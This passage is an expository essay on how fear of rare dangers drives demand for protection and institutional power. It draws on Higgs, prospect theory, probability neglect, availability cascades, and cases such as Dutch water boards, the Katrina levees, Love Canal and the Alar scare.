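# How fear of unlikely dangers creates demand for protection and gives institutions power

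## The claim and the terms needed to test it

People and governments spend money on protection against harms that seldom happen, from house fires to terrorist attacks. The insurers, engineers, police forces and regulators who supply this protection earn a living from it, and some also gain legal authority. A familiar argument in politics and economics holds that fear of an unlikely danger creates demand for protection, that the demand enriches or empowers the suppliers, and that the suppliers keep what they gained after the fear has passed. Critics have made this argument against armies, drug police and public-health agencies, and some now make it against companies that build artificial intelligence and warn of its dangers.

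Several terms in that argument are used loosely in everyday speech and need fixed definitions. A *rare danger* is a harm of any size, from a cracked window to a flooded city, that has a low probability in any one year, as far as anyone can judge. *Protection* is anything that people buy, or that an authority imposes, to prevent a harm, limit it or pay for it, including locks, insurance, policing and regulation. The *market for protection* consists of the buyers and sellers of protection, including governments that buy it on the public's behalf. *Institutional influence* covers an organisation's budget, its legal powers, its control over who may act, and the deference that others give its judgement.

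### The five links

The economist Robert Higgs argued that no government could last more than a day without popular fear. He made the claim in an essay published by the Independent Institute, where he was a senior fellow, and announced the draft in *Fear as the most fundamental government resource* (Higgs, 2005). He argued that private firms also benefit from fear, since defence contractors stoke fear of foreign enemies, broadcasters use it to win audiences, and consultants write studies that call for further studies. Higgs called fear "a depreciating asset" because people begin to doubt a predicted threat when it fails to arrive. A government then has to renew the alarm, as he believed American officials did in the Cold War by announcing one "gap" in weapons or troops after another. He relied on examples he chose himself and did not measure how fear and budgets move together.

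His account merges five claims that each need their own evidence. Each claim depends on the one before it, so the account fails if any of them is false.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People perceive a danger | Surveys or purchases show that they take a rare danger seriously | Most people have not heard of it, or treat its probability as zero |
| 2. Alarm spreads | Worry grows among people who have no new information of their own | Worry stays with the few who study the danger or live near it |
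| 3. People demand protection | Purchases, votes or petitions for protection rise after the alarm | People say they worry but will not pay, or buy only because a lender or a law obliges them |
| 4. Suppliers gain revenue or powers | Sales, budgets or legal authority grow after demand does, and faster than in fields without an alarm | The growth began earlier, or the alarm costs suppliers money through bans, lawsuits or lost customers |
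| 5. The gains outlast the alarm | Budgets and powers stay above their old level once worry has subsided | Sales fall back, laws lapse, agencies close |

Much of this evidence concerns timing. Congress had failed to act on oil-spill legislation for more than ten years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. According to *US Environmental Policy and Politics*, the spill prompted Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act a year later, which required companies to submit contingency plans to the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency. This sequence fits the claim that alarm leads to new powers, but it fits equally well with the explanation that the spill taught legislators something true about tankers. An accident alarms and informs people at the same time, so dates alone cannot separate the two effects.

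*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) described how public attention to a problem rises and then fades, often once people see what a remedy would cost. Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes governments set up while attention is rising "almost always persist". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked the pattern against 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the years before and after a peak, activity averaged 66 percent higher afterwards. Defence had 13 such events in 1933–39, 250 in the 1940s and 81 in the 1950s. These figures show that reorganisation stayed more frequent, but they count abolitions as well as foundings. New foundings alone also tended to be higher after a peak than before it.

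An institution that keeps its power after public fear fades may simply be doing its job, because the danger can remain. The risk of flooding, for example, does not fall when people stop worrying about it. The more serious charge is that an institution has kept the power it gained even though both the fear and the need for protection have passed. Higgs makes this kind of charge with his ratchet effect, the claim that government powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back.

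### Expected loss

Anyone who says that people pay too much for protection, or too little, needs a yardstick. The standard one is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Take a house worth $200,000 that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any given year:

1/1,000 × $200,000 = $200 a year

The $200 is an average. In almost every year the owner loses nothing, and in a very bad one she loses the house. Over thirty years, her chance of losing it is about 3 percent. The $200 makes more sense from an insurer's side. A company that covers 10,000 such houses, far enough apart that one fire cannot destroy several, can expect about ten to burn each year. It pays out about $2 million, or $200 per house, and has to charge more than that to cover its staff and profit.

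So an owner can reasonably pay $260, giving up an average of $60 a year to be rid of a small chance of ruin. A price of $2,000 would need another explanation, which we could not identify from the price alone. She might believe that fire is ten times as likely as it is, perhaps through probability weighting (the tendency to act as if a stated small probability were larger than it is), or she might know the odds and hate the thought of losing her home.

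The same calculation gives a value for other kinds of protection. New wiring that halves the chance of a fire saves $100 a year in expected loss, and so does a sprinkler that halves the damage. The calculation works badly for things that money cannot replace. The economists Cook and Graham pointed out that the existing theory of insurance and protection covered goods with a proper market value, which unique or irreplaceable goods lack. Many of the rare dangers people fear most are threats to life, so a dollar figure is only a starting point for valuing protection against them.

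### Locks and flood walls

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* distinguishes private goods from public ones. A flood wall is a public good because one resident's safety behind it takes nothing away from another's, and nobody can exclude a resident from its protection, even one who paid nothing. A lock is a private good because it protects only its owner's house.

Goods like the wall can go unprovided even when everyone wants them. The encyclopedia entry gives an example in which Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for something that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth buying. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains the full 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they go without it.

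Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain, each with an expected flood loss of $200 a year, and a wall costing $120,000 a year would end the danger. The wall would prevent $200,000 in expected losses each year at a cost of $120 per house. But no owner will spend $120,000 to save her own $200, and each would rather keep her $120 and let the others pay.

The usual remedy is a collective buyer with the power to make everyone pay. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless the state repaid them from a compulsory levy, because no one can collect a toll from a passing ship. A body that can raise such a levy already has a budget and a legal power. Unlike someone buying a lock, it must choose one level of safety for everybody, since people living behind the same wall cannot each choose how much protection it gives them. Asking them what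 safety is worth does not help much, because people who expect to be taxed according to their answer will understate it. The buyer therefore relies on an expert's estimate of the danger, and whoever makes the estimate gains some deference.

People do sometimes manage without such a body. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that much depends on how separate contributions combine. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. He illustrated this with a round island called Anarchia. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells the example with four landowners, and if one of them builds a low dike, the whole island floods. An owner who skimps floods his own land too, so he has less reason to skimp. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, free riding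 was indeed lowest under the weakest-link rule. The owners must still trust one another, because a high dike is wasted money unless every neighbour builds one too.

As Dutch farmers brought more land under cultivation, maintaining their own dikes was no longer enough, because water came in through other people's, according to the Watersnoodmuseum's *The Netherlands Waterland*. Protecting one person's land could also harm a neighbour's. When the count of Holland dammed the Oude Rijn to protect his low-lying land, he flooded the bishop of Utrecht's. The two agreed in 1255 to remove the dam, and the country's first water board, Rijnland, dates from that settlement. Landowners at first maintained the works with their own labour. After the Middle Ages, the boards charged levies on land instead, and *Dutch regional water authorities* links this change to professional staff and a growing bureaucracy.

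Their successors have institutional influence in every sense of the term. *The Dutch Water Authority Model* (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017), a booklet the water authorities published themselves, puts their share of public spending on water at €2.9 billion in 2016. The average home-owning household paid them €321 in tax that year. The authorities write bye-laws, and since 2012 they have been able to impose light penalties for minor breaches. As a rule, nobody may build, dig or plant on a dike without their permission. Parliament showed them deference in 2007, when it largely followed their own proposals for reforming their elections and finances. The cabinet that took office in 2012 wanted to strike them from the constitution and eventually merge them into new regions, but in 2017 there were still 21 of them and the constitution still provided for them.

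### Who gains, and what is true

Havekes and colleagues also warn in the Dutch booklet that more than half the country would be under water without proper water management, and that the low-lying areas would be in trouble at once if the authorities stopped work for even a day. The organisations that published the booklet are funded by taxes that this warning helps to justify. That doesn't mean the land is any higher than they claim, which can only be checked by measuring the land and the water.

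A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it has an interest in being believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so her warning should raise a listener's estimate to 50 percent. A man who sells protection would warn of it 95 percent of the time if it were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate from 10 percent to only about 12. Because his warning adds little evidence but does not make the danger less likely, his profit is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to dismiss the danger.

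In *Mongers of Fear*, Higgs (2008) sorts public fears into fear of the government itself, fear of real threats and fear of spurious ones, and argues that the government tries to turn all three to its advantage. If he is right, the government can benefit from a threat whether it is real or spurious, so the benefit can't show which it is. His earlier essay for the Independent Institute goes further and asserts that hardly any of the announced threats has substance. That claim needs evidence about the threats themselves, because showing who benefits from them can't establish it.

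Institutions can also benefit from reassuring the public. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,500 people in 2005, according to *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Before the storm, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which designed and built the levee system around most of New Orleans, had repeatedly told the public that the system would hold against a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. The committee's investigators called that claim misleading in the chapter *Levees*. The Corps had never made a formal study to support it, and its own project manager conceded, "It's not really that." By 2004 the National Weather Service had told the Corps that, in a new model, even certain Category 2 storms overtopped parts of the system. Because its levees were already standing, the Corps had a reason to play the danger down, whether or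 not that reason influenced anyone there.

A true warning shows that some protection is worth having, but not how much power the protector should get. The committee concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* that officials did not lack information about what such a storm could do. Louisiana had created the Orleans Levee District in 1879 because of flooding. State law let the district tax and borrow for flood control, and also let it go into business. By 2005 it was running an airport and two marinas and leasing dock space to a riverboat casino. In the year to June 2005 it took in more than $24 million from property taxes and $14 million from its businesses. In 2003 it had spent $2.4 million on repairs to an ornamental fountain. It knew of a levee thought to be three feet too low, but wrote to its members of Congress for money instead of paying for the repair and claiming the cost back, as it had on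 earlier projects.

The investigators found from the board's minutes that members had spent more time on the businesses than on the flood defences. James Huey, the district's former president, replied, correctly, that the law also required the district to maintain recreational space and allowed its commercial ventures. The district's spending does not by itself explain the flood, since major breaches opened in walls that the Corps was responsible for designing and building.

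## How people judge small probabilities and when they buy protection

The simplest explanation for why people insure their houses is probability weighting, the tendency to give unlikely outcomes more weight in decisions than their probability warrants. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) suggested in *Prospect theory* that this tendency may contribute to the appeal of both insurance and gambling. If nearly everyone had it, sellers of protection against rare dangers could count on customers to pay well above their expected loss without being frightened first. The evidence supports this explanation for some people and contradicts it for many others, who will pay nothing for protection.

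### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the idea a formula. It replaces the stated probability of a loss, p, with a decision weight, w(p), which measures how heavily the loss counts in a person's choice:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. To estimate g, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a list of sure gains or losses, and the student chose between the gamble and each sure amount. Tversky and Kahneman took the point at which the student's preference switched as the gamble's cash value. For gambles in which students could lose money but not win any, the median estimate of g was 0.69.

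Take again the house worth $200,000 that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year. Raising 0.001 to the power 0.69 gives 0.00851, and raising 0.999 to the same power gives 0.99931. So:

w(0.001) = 0.00851 / (0.00851 + 0.99931)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.0084

0.0084 × $200,000 ≈ $1,700

The owner may know that the chance is 1 in 1,000, but she acts as if it were about 1 in 120, and as if her expected loss were $1,700 rather than $200.

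This calculation assumes that each further dollar lost hurts as much as the one before, but the students' choices suggested that it hurts less. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88, so a loss ten times as large hurts about 7.6 times as much. This makes losing a whole house somewhat less painful relative to paying a premium, and the most the owner would pay falls to about $880. They also found that losses hurt roughly twice as much as equal gains please, but this doesn't change the amount because the premium and the fire are both losses.

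Even $880 is more than four times the expected loss. But the formula fits the students' choices well only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and a 1-in-1,000 chance is one-fiftieth of that lower limit. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

A question about insuring a house against fire tests the formula better. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students the most they would pay to fully insure an imaginary house that would cost $125,000 to replace and had a 1-in-200 chance of catching fire each year. The table compares their median answer with the formula's prediction, and does the same for two gambles from the 1992 experiment.

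| Danger | Expected loss | Formula, every dollar counting equally | Formula, with the power 0.88 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $200 (Tversky and Kahneman) | $2 | $8 | $5 | $3 |
| 1% chance of losing $400 (Tversky and Kahneman) | $4 | $16 | $10 | $14 |
| 0.5% chance of a $125,000 fire (Wakker and colleagues) | $625 | $3,100 | $1,900 | $700 |

The median student would have paid 12 percent more than the expected loss of the house. Ordinary dislike of ruin explains a margin of that size without probability weighting. The question was hypothetical, but Wakker and colleagues argued that hypothetical questions about large sums can be more informative than real gambles for very small ones. The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied, and that variation is the main result in studies of insurance against rare losses.

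### Zero bids and high bids

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, ran two experiments in which people bid real money for insurance over many rounds. In the first, the possible loss was always $4 and its probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bid stayed close to the expected loss except at a probability of 0.01, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The second experiment kept the probability at 0.01 and raised the loss to $40. The bids again split into two groups, and the split remained after 50 rounds.

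The average of bids like these can be very misleading. Suppose ten people each have an expected loss of 40 cents, and six of them bid nothing while four bid $2. The average bid is 80 cents, which suggests that people will pay double the expected loss, but most of them will pay nothing. A seller who charged 80 cents would have four customers and make an average of 40 cents on each, before expenses.

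In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger used very small probabilities and much larger sums of money. They also found that many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Small stakes may therefore not be the only reason some people bid zero when the possible loss was $40.

Researchers disagree about whether people are more willing to insure against likely small losses or unlikely large ones. In the laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, suspected that other features of the earlier experiments had produced that result. They held the expected loss and the premium mark-up constant, and their subjects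 bought more insurance when the loss was less likely, as the weighting function predicts. They concluded that when people underinsure against real catastrophes, something besides the low probability must contribute.

Some people also behave much as the standard theory of insurance assumes. Kunreuther and Pauly, in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, ran an online experiment in which people decided over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane. Participants knew the probability and size of the loss and that neither would change, which made careful choice much easier than it is for most homeowners. Under these conditions, 63 percent made choices consistent with expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its actual probability.

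Measuring how strongly a person overweights small probabilities does not reliably predict what insurance she will buy, which suggests that this overweighting is not the main cause of insurance purchases. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured how strongly 1,730 people overweighted small probabilities, disliked losses and preferred certainty. They used the results in seventeen standard models of choice to predict twelve insurance decisions that each person made at various prices and probabilities. All seventeen models predicted the decisions poorly, and often did worse than random guesses. People were not choosing at random, since their decisions were coherent and somewhat correlated with the measured attitudes. But no formula of this type, including the one that gives $1,700 for the house, reliably predicts what a particular owner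 will pay.

### Probability neglect and dread

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion leads people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to its likelihood. If a tiny risk becomes ten times as likely, people give it about five times the weight under Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting formula, but the same weight as before under complete probability neglect.

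The clearest demonstration Sunstein cites is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. Some were told that taking part carried a chance of a $20 penalty, and others that it carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 at a 1 percent chance and $18 at a 99 percent chance. To avoid the shock, people would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. If they had valued the shock in proportion to its probability, they would have paid about 10 cents to avoid the 1 percent chance.

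Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and for half of the students he added a gruesome description of the cancer. With the tenfold increase in risk, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 (2.7 times) under the plain description and from $133 to $241 (1.8 times) under the gruesome one. The difference between the two increases was in the direction Sunstein expected, but it was not statistically significant.

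People can be insensitive to small probabilities without feeling any strong emotion. Sunstein reports that Kunreuther and colleagues found no difference in the average premium people would pay to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these figures, so they had nothing to compare it with. In another study, where people could compare, they would pay only 20 percent more for a safety measure that prevented three times as many serious injuries. Figures such as 1 in 100,000 mean little to most people, beyond sounding "small". Some of the apparent effect of fear may come from unfamiliarity with the numbers.

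Dread, a central idea in the psychologist Paul Slovic's work, is another reason two equally likely harms can provoke very different reactions. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) examines how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. People tend to care more about a hazard if they did not choose it, cannot control it, think it falls unfairly on some people, or find the harm especially horrible. Sunstein describes experiments by Sandman and colleagues that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas. People who read about nuclear waste felt more threatened and were readier to act, even when the stated risk was the same. The source of the radiation affected responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. However, the experiments recorded only what people said they would do, and people who say they will pay for protection do not always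 do so.

Some scholars see dread as a reasonable value that experts miss when they count only deaths. Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true but believes that neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public. Changing the odds can help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who thinks death by cancer is far worse than death in a crash has good reason to pay more to avoid any given chance of cancer, but this preference doesn't justify paying almost as much to avoid a 1 percent chance as a 99 percent chance.

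Some choices make no sense under any set of values. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people to make hypothetical insurance purchases and varied the descriptions of the policies. One group was willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered losses from terrorism than another group was for flight insurance that covered losses from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it must be worth at least as much. Sunstein's explanation is that the word "terrorism" brings up vivid images that crowd out thoughts about probability. The word may also have reminded people of a cause they would otherwise have overlooked, and so made a crash seem likelier. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein concedes that the two explanations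 are often hard to separate in practice. Johnson and colleagues also cited examples from real insurance markets which suggest that the same distortions affect actual purchases.

### Description and experience

People in these experiments read the probabilities. A homeowner has usually seen no such figure and may rely on her own experience. To imitate her position, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds and showed them after every choice what each option had paid. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) let people draw sample outcomes from each option before making one choice that counted. In both experiments people gave rare outcomes too little weight, although people who read the odds tend to give them too much.

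Part of the reason is that a rare event seldom turns up in a short record. Over thirty years, about 97 percent of the owners of houses like the one above will never have a fire. If they judged only by their own history, they would put the yearly chance at zero. An owner who had one fire in those thirty years would put it at 1 in 30, which is more than thirty times too high. Experience alone can therefore produce the split seen in the insurance experiments, where a large group ignores the danger and a small group overestimates it.

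Insurance records show a similar preference for protection against familiar losses. Browne and colleagues (2015) used data from a German insurer to compare demand for flood and bicycle theft insurance. Customers preferred to insure against bicycle theft, even after the researchers accounted for the expected loss from each danger. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because a flood, unlike a bicycle theft, can ruin a household. According to *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, consumers are also keen to insure against small financial losses and prefer low deductibles (the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays).

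Purchases also follow recent events. Sunstein, citing Slovic's work, reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then declines steadily as memories fade. House prices in American areas where a flood is expected about once in a hundred years also respond disproportionately to floods of the past decade, while prices in areas where one is expected every five hundred years do not seem to reflect the risk at all.

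People who buy protection after a disaster may be responding reasonably to new information about the risk. Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that her river floods once in 20 years or once in 100 years. If it floods this year, she should become 83 percent confident that it floods once in 20 years. Ten dry years should then lower her confidence only to about 77 percent, because dry decades are common on both kinds of river. Her estimate of the yearly chance of a flood would fall from 4.3 percent to 4.1 percent, so she would have almost as much reason to hold a policy as in the year after the flood. If she drops it during those ten years, forgetting is a better explanation than learning about the river. Insurers' prices also affect sales after a disaster, so a fall in the number of policies is not an exact measure of forgetting.

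### What moves people from neglect to purchase

The people who bid zero may be following a sensible rule. Kunreuther has proposed that people have a threshold, not consciously chosen, below which they treat a probability as zero. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) explain that such a threshold could be useful because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. An owner who suspects that the danger is tiny may decide not to look into it, and so not buy insurance even when it is cheap. In their theory she would make a good decision if she had the figures, so insurers and state regulators could increase sales by making them easier to get.

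Stating the same risk over a longer period can lift it above the threshold. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after researchers told them that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. A person who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, which at those odds gives her about a 1 percent chance of dying on one of them. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, see potential in presenting flood risk this way. That would mean telling the owner of the house in the example about the 3 percent chance over thirty years instead of the yearly 1 in 1,000. They also note that the effect may not last, because there is evidence that people ignore stated probabilities once they decide repeatedly and see the results.

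Not knowing the odds can also make people buy protection. When Schade and colleagues gave people a vague probability of loss instead of an exact figure, fewer refused to pay anything and the rest offered more. Their offers then depended much more on how worried they felt than on how likely they thought the loss was. Increasing the vague probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay. However, Botzen and colleagues (2015) found that people who worry more about flooding also believe that floods are more likely and more damaging, so worry and judgements of probability are not entirely separate.

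A seller of protection has a reason to arouse worry even when the danger is real and the product is good, because a vivid account of one fire may sell more policies than an accurate table of fire statistics. Public authorities can use the same method to overcome neglect of a genuine danger, but it works equally well for a danger that is not genuine. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of real cases in which things went wrong. In *Probability Neglect*, he recommends that a government trying to raise concern about a genuine danger draw attention to the worst case instead of quoting statistics.

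Calming people is harder than alarming them. Discussing an unlikely danger tends to raise people's concern, even when most of what they hear is reassurance that seems trustworthy, partly because discussion makes the danger easier to picture. People also value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount. They will pay more to cut a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent. A supplier who promises to eliminate a danger therefore has an advantage over one who honestly offers to reduce it, although few forms of protection against fire or flood can eliminate the danger.

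People think more about the odds when they have to give up their own money or time for protection. Sunstein describes a study in which frequent air travellers were willing to give up less money and less waiting time to reduce a small risk of an aircraft disaster. Expecting to queue at security repeatedly may have led them to ask how much safer the queue made them. Competition can also make prices better reflect the odds. Some buyers notice the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 1,000,000, and Sunstein expects their choices to push prices in the right direction for everyone else.

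Ignoring a very small risk may be sensible for an individual, whose attention is limited, but it can be a mistake for a government. In Sunstein's example, an individual might do best to disregard a 1-in-500,000 risk, but the risk deserves a good deal of attention if 200 million people face it. At those odds, about 400 of them would be harmed. Each person has little reason to investigate the danger on her own, and may give it no more thought when voting than when shopping.

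## How alarm about a danger spreads

Few people investigate rare dangers themselves, so most judge them by what others say. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain public alarm as an availability cascade, in which repeating a belief makes it more credible, which leads more people to repeat it. The name refers to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think a danger is more likely when it comes to mind easily, as it does after they have heard about it repeatedly.

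### How a cascade builds

Suppose a woman hears three neighbours say that a buried waste dump is giving people cancer. She has taken no measurements, but she believes them because she thinks they can't all be wrong. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider this irrational, because checking the claim herself would take a lot of time. But one of the three may have doubted the story and repeated it only to avoid seeming callous. She doesn't know he doubted it, so she counts him as a believer and becomes afraid partly because of a belief he only pretended to hold.

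The pressure to agree can be strong even when nothing is at stake. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing planted participants unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. About a third of their own answers were also wrong. Errors became much rarer when one planted participant disagreed with the others.

A cascade also needs people who differ in how readily they speak up. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), on which Kuran and Sunstein draw, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. For example, one of ten families living beside a dump might find black sludge in its basement and complain whatever the others do. Two families have a threshold of two, and the other seven have thresholds of three, four and so on up to nine. One complaint is not enough to move any of them,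 so the first family complains alone. If a campaigner who has seen no sludge also complains, the two families with a threshold of two join in, and their complaints prompt the rest to follow in turn until all ten families have complained.

| Voices heard so far | Families that now join | Total voices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the first family and the campaigner) | The two that need 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Those that need 3 and 4 | 6 |
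| 6 | Those that need 5 and 6 | 8 |
| 8 | Those that need 7 and 8 | 10 |
| 10 | The one that needs 9 | 11 |

Eleven voices now call the dump dangerous, but only one family has seen anything. Suppose a report like theirs is three times as likely if the dump is dangerous as if it is harmless. A newcomer who thought there was, say, a 10 percent chance that the dump was dangerous should then raise that estimate to 25 percent. If the newcomer mistook the eleven voices for eleven independent and equally strong reports, the estimate would rise to more than 99.99 percent.

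Without the campaigner, only the first of the ten families would have complained, even though the sludge was the same. Kuran and Sunstein use small differences like this to explain why similar countries can settle on opposite views of one danger, as France and the United States did with nuclear power. A cascade can also leave a serious danger unmentioned, because people who hear nobody else worry may keep their own worries to themselves.

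Once a belief is widely accepted, a person who questions it alone risks her reputation and is unlikely to change other minds. Kuran and Sunstein therefore expect the belief, and the laws based on it, to survive evidence against it. They also expect sudden reversals, because a small shock can lead many people to voice their hidden doubts at once. A theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute unless its users specify beforehand which one they expect.

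### Campaigners

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start or steer a cascade. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise the most extravagant damages awards. Availability entrepreneurs may work for a charity, a newspaper, a company or a government, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Many, perhaps most, believe what they say, since they spend their time among people who believe it too.

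American newspapers regularly report that suicides rise around Christmas, although the rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is no higher than usual. Kuran and Sunstein trace the story partly to suicide hotlines, which raise money most easily at the end of the tax year. They add that the money may save more lives than are lost because of the false story.

An entrepreneur does not need much power to start an alarm. A weak group that chooses the right moment and incident can beat a stronger one, and afterwards it will look as though it had more resources from the start. So a group's influence after an alarm is poor evidence that it was influential beforehand.

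### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the city's board of education for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

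Lois Gibbs, a housewife who read the newspaper stories about chemical waste at Love Canal in June 1978, took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. In August the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril". The governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency. In 1980 someone leaked a study commissioned by the Justice Department that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but Kuran and Sunstein found that its conclusions had no appreciable effect.

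Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage, although the EPA was already drafting it when the publicity began. In *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, Clapp (2009) traces the congressional hearings behind the law to Love Canal and similar cases in other communities.

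In 1999, Kuran and Sunstein wrote that no one had proven that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", had ever posed a significant risk to anyone. The contamination did occur. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) describes the site as one of the most seriously contaminated in the country and reports that sampling found many volatile chemicals in the basement air of adjacent homes.

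It is hard to establish whether the chemicals at Love Canal made people ill. Researchers followed 5,052 former residents and counted 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, about 5 percent fewer than expected from rates in New York State outside New York City. Bladder cancer was 44 percent more common than expected and kidney cancer 48 percent. There were too few cases to rule out chance, but other studies have linked both cancers to chemicals like those in the canal. The leaked chromosome study had no control group and relied on a few volunteers. A better-designed comparison with another neighbourhood found no excess chromosome damage.

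Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, counted 725 deaths over the same years, 4 percent more than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Fatal heart attacks were 39 percent more common than in the state but no more common than in the surrounding county. Deaths from accidents, suicide and other injuries were 41 percent above the state's rate, and among women they were almost twice the state's rate. The researchers could not rule out effects from the toxic chemicals or from psychological stress, so the alarm may have caused some of the harm.

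The findings on births are more disputed. The Sun Journal reported that the state's preliminary results showed high rates of birth defects, but the researchers cautioned that small numbers could have skewed them. According to Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, Gibbs called the state's work a "final whitewash" and complained that it covered only illnesses that state databases track. By contrast, Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* held that former residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. That summary fits the overall totals for deaths and cancers better than it fits the preliminary figures on births.

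This evidence counts against the claim that Love Canal was a mass poisoning, and partly supports Kuran and Sunstein. It can't show that staying would have been safe, because the researchers mostly counted illnesses and deaths among people who had already left as a result of the alarm. They also had no usable records of cancers before 1979.

### Alar and TWA Flight 800

Apple growers sprayed their trees with Alar to keep the fruit from dropping early. Alar is about 1 percent UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer was halfway through a study in which rodents exposed to high levels of UDMH developed more tumours. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these tentative results that about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple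 marked with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for the story to "achieve a life of its own", and it did. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market later that year.

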